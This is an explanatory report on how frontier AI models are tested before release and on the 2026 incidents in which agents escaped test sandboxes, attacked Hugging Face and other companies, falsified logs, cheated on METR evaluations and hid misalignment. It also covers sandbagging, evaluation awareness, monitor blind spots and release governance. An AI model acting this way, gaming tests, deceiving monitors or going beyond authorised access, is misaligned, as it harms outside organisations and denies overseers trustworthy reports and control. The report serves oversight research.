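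The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since the model would have got some of those questions wrong. Just scoring the same test differently moved the model from well below the expert baseline to above it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside testers with little time or limited access are more likely to miss abilities, and also to overestimate them.

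### Evaluation awareness

Models can often tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

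That experiment measured whether the model could recognise a test when asked. The model raised the subject unprompted much less often. In tests for scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own), GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed awareness of an alignment test 27% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

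A model's awareness that it is being tested is a problem for testers if it changes what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that it was in a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

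Testers worry most about this pattern, but the evidence comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and the writer calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 also looked unusually honest on the writer's wider benchmark, cheating about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so the low rate may partly reflect its ability to spot the benchmark's traps.

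Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scores how far awareness of a test influenced the model's choices. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the judge connected such awareness to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't correct the audit's results for the model's awareness of being tested.

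*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a model. The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

### Sandbagging

In experiments, researchers have observed models deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. Testers can look for it by giving a model a reason to fail and seeing whether its score drops. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, gave an incentive to answer incorrectly to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in the summer of 2026. OpenAI reports that Sol's accuracy did not drop.

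The result is reassuring, but it shows only that Sol didn't respond to that incentive in that test. A model that detected the test's purpose could answer honestly there and still underperform elsewhere.

The AI Security Institute also checked whether Sol would sabotage safety research by doing it badly on purpose. It found no confirmed cases when Sol started the work itself. When the institute gave Sol a half-finished task in which sabotage had already begun, Sol actively continued the sabotage about 1% of the time. In 76% of those cases, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but didn't tell the user. The institute advised caution about the low rates, partly because Sol showed awareness of being tested in 9% of the half-finished tasks.

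### Cheating, and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Some models get high scores by breaking the rules. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* described cases where the model recognised that it was taking a web research test and decrypted the answers. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 15%.

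Cheating became the main difficulty when METR evaluated Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint, to a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, and to the model's raw written reasoning. It also provided a setup guide for its coding software, Codex, and gave updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

METR first tested Sol on its usual time-horizon tasks and found that it cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

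METR's standard method is to mark cheating as failure, but it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR could leave out the cheating attempts, count them as failures or count them as successes, and none of these treatments is clearly right. When METR left them out, it had no data for several of its few long tasks. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for solving problems it avoided.

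The choice also affects how Sol compares with its rivals. At 11.3 hours, it was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At more than 270 hours, it would have been beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably.

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. These conclusions may well be right, but they rest largely on evidence from OpenAI, whose model METR was evaluating.

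METR focused on Sol's capabilities, but it also noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. OpenAI suggested that such behaviour might come partly from training the model to be more persistent.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because if OpenAI could detect and report these problems, it would probably also detect worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Determining whether a model behaves well or is hiding its misbehaviour would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which a traditional pre-deployment evaluation doesn't provide.

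OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of this review, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Tests that have become too easy

Researchers call a test saturated when models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer show which of the strong models is better. OpenAI had to replace most of its old hacking challenges for this reason, and chose 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 96.7% on the new set.

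A saturated test can also make a new model look weaker than it is. On the 60 biology questions, all three GPT-5.6 models scored below GPT-5.5, and OpenAI suspected the difference was noise.

The problem also affects tests of whether humans could monitor a model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, from September 2026, used 37 benchmarks to measure how well Astra can solve problems without writing out its reasoning. This matters because monitors often rely on written reasoning to notice misbehaviour. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 had saturated only 4. With so many scores near the maximum, the curve used to estimate the time horizon fitted less well.

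### Differences between the tested model and the released system

Testers sometimes examine a different version of the model from the one people receive, as when biology experts tested an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview. The same model can also behave differently when the software around it changes.

Williams and colleagues tried to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. One behaviour was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for information. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

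To find out why, they reran GPT-5.4 in the test setup on conversations from its own release and compared the results with its real replies. Most of the error came from differences between the test setup and the live product. If the setup had matched the product perfectly, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

Pre-deployment tests don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Some don't measure what they are supposed to, for example because a model can use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Others miss changes that matter to users. When researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm, the models became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Testers also can't anticipate everything people will try. Putting a harmful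 request in the past tense has been enough to get around some models' safety training.

### When tests overstate the danger

Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, November 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The models were working as agents on long tasks and came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six made the right decision less often in the tests.

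The researchers think this may be because the models misunderstood what the tests were for. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This kind of misunderstanding may be common, since GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests.

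This seems to conflict with the experiment in which one added line cut Fable 5.2's cheating, but the models and tasks were different, and that line also gave away some of the purpose by stating that the benchmark measured behaviour. Evaluation awareness doesn't have one fixed effect that testers could subtract from every score.

Searching for bad behaviour can also exaggerate the risk. Jones and colleagues note that testers who optimise their prompts until a model fails may find a failure that would never come up in practice. The same kind of search can still miss real dangers if testers look in the wrong place.

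### How well the remedies work

One remedy is to make the tests more like real use. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an older model, remove its last reply and have the new model write one instead. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real ones.

The method was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among types of forbidden content whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, it got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts. It was less successful at predicting GPT-5.4's exact rates. In only 11 of 20 categories, it beat the assumption that the rate would stay the same.

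A simulation based on old conversations can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. And the old conversations may never involve tasks that require a new model's added abilities.

Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and use outside services. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that testers want to predict. The researchers therefore had another AI model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated work for real work only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulating model had the original code, past records and other aids.

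Another remedy is to read the model's written reasoning. The AI Security Institute found that monitors of GPT-5.6 Sol were much more reliable when they could see its reasoning than when they could see only its actions. In its reasoning, Sol would often describe a strategy as cheating, and then play it down or leave it out in its report to the user.

This works only while models' written reasoning continues to reveal their intentions. OpenAI tested whether Sol could follow instructions to alter its reasoning, such as by avoiding certain words. Sol succeeded in 1.3% of cases where the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5. The rate is still low, but OpenAI is investigating the increase. A fall in suspicious reasoning can also be hard to interpret. Apollo found that Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, but Sol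 may have been less aware of the tests or just less likely to mention them.

Researchers can look for a model's unspoken awareness of being tested in its internal activity, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2. They can also try to suppress that awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, who altered a model's internal activity and made it behave more as it would in real use. The result is promising, but it doesn't prove that the altered model behaves exactly as the released one will. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that different ideas about a test affect a model's behaviour differently, so reducing the total amount of awareness is not a reliable goal.

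Finally, developers can continue testing after release and compare their predictions with what happens. OpenAI has made this comparison during internal deployment. It predicted from simulations that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real use, it found an increase of similar size, although such actions remained rare.

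OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as with Sol. It acknowledged that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show, and is also introducing broad monitoring for misaligned behaviour. Monitoring covers far more conversations than any set of tests, so it can catch much rarer behaviour, but often only after the model has done something harmful.

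## What can go wrong before a model is released?

A model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* explained why a test just before public release comes too late for some serious risks. Someone could steal the model, or an insider could misuse it in secret. The model itself, working as an agent inside the company, could also pursue a goal nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers.

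METR contrasted AI with products such as cars, toys and medical devices. Crash tests work because a badly designed car hurts hardly anyone until people start driving it, and it mainly endangers the people who bought it. A company may start using an AI model internally months before launching it, and the model may harm people who have never used it. METR thought research on dangerous pathogens was a better comparison, because society requires strong security for that research long before anyone has a product to sell.

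Theft is also hard to reverse. A company can end the risks from public or staff use by withdrawing the model or stopping its staff from using it, but someone can still steal the weights as long as they exist. After a theft, the company can only use further tests to find out how dangerous the stolen model is.

METR still considered pre-deployment tests necessary. It also wanted companies to act earlier, by forecasting a model's abilities before training it, testing for dangerous abilities before wide internal use at the latest, securing the weights, and telling the public about the risks of unreleased models.

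The events of 2026 provide good evidence for the third risk, harmful action by the model itself, but little evidence about the other two, because none of the known incidents involved thieves or malicious employees.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it never intended to release. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, with no direct internet access. They could get software packages from an internal store. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the following sequence:

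| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12–13 May | During training, agents start leaving notes for each other in the package store |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store, and around this time an OpenAI team notices some forbidden access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator rights over the store; an alert goes off, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
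| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks out the store; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes its hacking tests |
| 8–9 July | Agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and discover the connection |
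| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents ran code on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The commercial AI models it first tried for its investigation refused to analyse the attack records, so it used a model with downloadable weights instead.

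OpenAI had several chances to prevent the breach. One of its teams had noticed agents misbehaving more than six weeks earlier, and in June its staff had traced an alert to the right test. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know how significant the agents' communication was. It also says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the people who received the June alert let the test continue.

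Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent coordinated much of the work beforehand and gave other agents hundreds of assignments.

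The models attacked another company, and OpenAI (2026) said in July that they were trying to get the test's solutions. METR later found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to generate the secret codes that proved success, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the codes. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

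The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see, and that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated graders rather than people.

The outside investigation had limits. The researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone.

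### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. By the next day, it had found three incidents. It started notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

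All three incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, a security company. Claude had to break into a simulated computer and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In four runs, it extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In every run, it identified the system as real but continued the attack.

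Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

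In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic found that its search had missed some runs with internet access. One contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic had therefore released Opus 4.6 without knowing about the incident.

The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic says that a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and that Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four known cases again is a useful check on the method, but an AI reviewer can still miss incidents, and people could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts to check.

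Anthropic regularly ran these evaluations before releases. The evidence of misbehaviour was in its test records, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests had finished. OpenAI (2026) reported a similar case in August, in which one of its models had exploited a real website during a misconfigured Irregular test.

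### The British institute's incident

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem between 25 and 28 July, while testing seven models on simulated networks in 122 runs. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. The institute informed OpenAI on 3 August, and the incident became public the next day.

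AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

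Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The difference suggests that the model mattered as well as the set-up. However, the runs weren't fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

### OpenAI's pause

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

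On 20 September, another model got past its restrictions during a training run. While working on an information-retrieval task, it found a gap in the internet filter and reached a public chatbot. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. That was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took more than a week to connect the break-in to its models. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed.

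IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) that OpenAI had paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. The public ChatGPT service continued as normal. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) that the company expected to have to pause again as other problems emerged.

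OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI decided not to restart the affected run, even though its training rewards already penalised escapes of this kind. It planned a new run with more alignment measures instead.

The September incident was less serious than the July breach, but it is important evidence for METR's argument because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything and the model was still in training.

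### Was it the set-up or the model?

All three sets of hacking tests had faults that made trouble more likely. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. The institute had not told its agents how they could use the internet, and in some runs a badly worded prompt implied that they could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. In the third set, Irregular's misconfiguration made Anthropic's instructions false.

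In July, Anthropic initially judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, so it seemed reasonable for them to treat everything they found as part of it. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on their own statements. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, which it described as interpreting evidence in ways that justify continuing, and for recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

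The best evidence for this came from rerunning the models from partway through the original transcripts, with some details changed. When Anthropic made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when there were clues that it had no permission. The research model's decision to stop had looked encouraging in July, but it continued its attack in most reruns.

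Anthropic also built a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Before taking the action, the newer models always wrote that they thought the environment was simulated, which makes it hard to know what they would do in a real one.

OpenAI attributed the July breach to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that misled other agents. In its preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software it uses in its products made models more than 99% less likely to attack outside systems. Transformer called the breach a textbook case of misalignment and pointed out that AI companies run models internally without the usual protections.

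Both readings are partly true. Simple changes to the set-up would have prevented most of these incidents, but a well-behaved model would not have attacked real people and companies just because a test was badly designed. Three organisations also found such behaviour in the same month, which makes the Hugging Face breach look less like a one-off. The institute's incident is especially hard to blame on set-up alone, because some of its agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

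The behaviour also appeared outside hacking tests. OpenAI found that an earlier long-running model, used inside the company, often looked for ways out of its sandbox when it hit an obstacle. Previous models had stopped and returned to the user.

Training may be part of the explanation. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes been rewarded for cheating or for breaking into parts of their environment, and that this behaviour became more common during training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the company's released models did nothing as severe. But Anthropic could not find a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which had not become more common during the training runs the company examined.

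### When to check

Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview came just before wide internal use, the latest point METR had recommended for testing. The incidents of 2026 suggest that even this can be too late, since OpenAI's agents were already getting around restrictions during training. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, drawing the same conclusion after the July breach: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

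But testing earlier isn't enough, because most of these incidents happened during tests. Developers test a model because they don't yet know what it can do, so they have to secure the test environment as though the model were very capable. They need isolation and monitoring in place before the first dangerous test and throughout training.

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to use a sandbox that has no internet access by default, and to verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution. The prompt should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if the sandbox has a hole. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model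 goes out of bounds.

These measures have drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers. Cutting off the internet also makes a hacking test less realistic, so the test may understate what an attacker could do with the model. No sandbox is certain to contain a model, either. In the Axios article, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says it's hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

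Monitors can fail too. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from its incidents. But monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

Reviews tied to releases can also miss models that a company does not plan to release. METR published its pre-deployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. On the same day, agents in OpenAI's hacking test, including one running the research prototype, took control of the package store. OpenAI had no plans to release the prototype, so a release review would never have covered it. A review on a fixed date could include every model that a company is training or using at the time.

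Anthropic's risk reports already cover unreleased models, and METR has reviewed parts of two of them, but the reviews took time. METR published its review of one section of the February 2026 report on 8 May, and its reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. Only five days passed from the start of the agents' new message board to the end of the attack, including the break-in at Hugging Face. A review every few months can't stop an attack that fast, but reviewers can check whether alarms work and whether staff have the authority to act on them. After the June alert, OpenAI's staff had two weeks to stop the agents from reaching Hugging Face.

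## Who inside the company decides on release, and who checks them?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive or other top managers make the final decision on a release, after staff specialists have gathered and criticised the evidence. Anthropic described one such decision in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote a report on whether Opus 4.5 had crossed any capability thresholds. A separate group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviewed and criticised the report. Both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. The two decided which level of protection the model needed.

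The evidence they received was ambiguous. One threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Opus 4.5 scored at about the level where benchmarks alone could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees who used the model heavily. None thought it could do the job. On biological weapons, Anthropic admitted that it was less sure than it would have liked, partly because it knew little about the state weapons programmes that the threshold concerned. It concluded that the model had crossed neither threshold.

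That may well have been correct. But once the benchmarks were no longer conclusive, the decision depended on the opinions of people who worked for the company.

### What safety frameworks contain

The thresholds come from a company's safety framework, its written rules for testing models for severe risks and responding to the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025:

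| Element | Companies that include it |
| --- | --- |
| Protections against misuse of a deployed model | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that aims to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

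Six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. Three of the twelve companies had no conditions for halting a deployment, so their overseers have no written standard for blocking one.

Companies can also weaken such conditions later. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that general promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to doing the latter alone.

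Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops while others continue could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models able to automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors and has no strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. In the second, all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse.

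OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the change doesn't raise the overall level of risk.

The argument about rivals is reasonable, but it makes a release decision much harder to check. A reviewer must also judge competitors' models and protections, and Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell whether either of its two situations applies.

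Company leaders can still pause when no binding promise requires it. Anthropic states in its policy that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

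### Who can overrule whom

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and make the deployment decisions that follow from it. After deciding, they send their decision, the report and the staff's criticisms to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has no financial stake in the company and can appoint most of its directors.

The exception is a decision that relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a dangerous model adds little risk because other companies' models already pose much the same danger. The board and the trust must then both approve the risk report. A stricter rule is sensible here, since any company in a race could use that argument to excuse almost any release.

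At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that leadership can reject. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025 for OpenAI's restructuring, the committee can halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it.

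OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also requires the company to write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI (2026) published the framework on 28 May to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The justification must include foreseeable conditions that would make it invalid, which gives a later reviewer something definite to check. OpenAI may also treat a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence if it can't rule this out, and the company says it has done so.

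Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* assigns the release decision to committees. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. In the 2025 versions, once a model reaches one of these levels, Google can release it only after a corporate governance body has judged the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version's examples of such bodies include DeepMind's AGI Safety Council.

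| Company | Who makes the decision | Who reviews or objects | Who else can stop a release | If people disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal reviewers and other staff | Board and trust, if marginal risk is a major part of the case | The two executives decide; the policy has no tie-break between them |
| OpenAI | Company leadership | Safety Advisory Group | The board's safety committee | Leadership can reject the group's advice, and the committee can overrule leadership |
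| Google DeepMind (2025 rules) | A corporate governance body | Staff who prepare and review the safety case | No separate body named | No detailed public procedure |

OpenAI's committee has the clearest written power to stop a release against management's wishes. It can use that power only if it learns about a problem in time, and most of what it learns comes from management.

The three companies also differ in who controls changes to their rules. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, after consulting the trust. OpenAI presents important changes to its Frontier Governance Framework to the board committee "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring approval. Even with its approval requirement, Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The last revised the threshold for automated AI research because it had proved hard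 to define.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when test scores and human testers disagree. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. That May, the company explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

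The automated tests had generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of people using the old one, users had also seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it.

The company therefore had to choose between good numbers and a vague unease, and it relied on the numbers, which it later called the wrong decision.

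OpenAI had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought that this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The A/B tests also measured how much users liked the answers. A model that had learned to please people would do well on such a test, so the result was poor evidence that the update was good for them.

OpenAI then changed its rules. Someone must now explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, weighing testers' impressions as well as scores. Like other safety risks, problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch even if the A/B tests look good. OpenAI also promised to build tests for sycophancy (the term for this kind of flattery), give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users choose to try models early.

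These are good changes because a tester's objection can now count without a bad score to support it. The safety framework would not have helped here, since its thresholds concerned dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. But someone in the company still has to decide how much weight to give an expert's unease when a popular product is ready to launch.

### Decisions before staff can use a model

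When the incidents of summer 2026 happened, no one had yet decided whether to release some of the models involved. OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. In September, it published initial guidelines for the safety cases it wants for frontier training. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how teams operate and the investigation of misaligned behaviour.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to continue, which must argue that continuing is safe enough. Missing evidence counts against continuing. Under a capability threshold, by contrast, work usually continues unless testers find that a model has crossed it. OpenAI was still writing its safety case framework when it published the guidelines.

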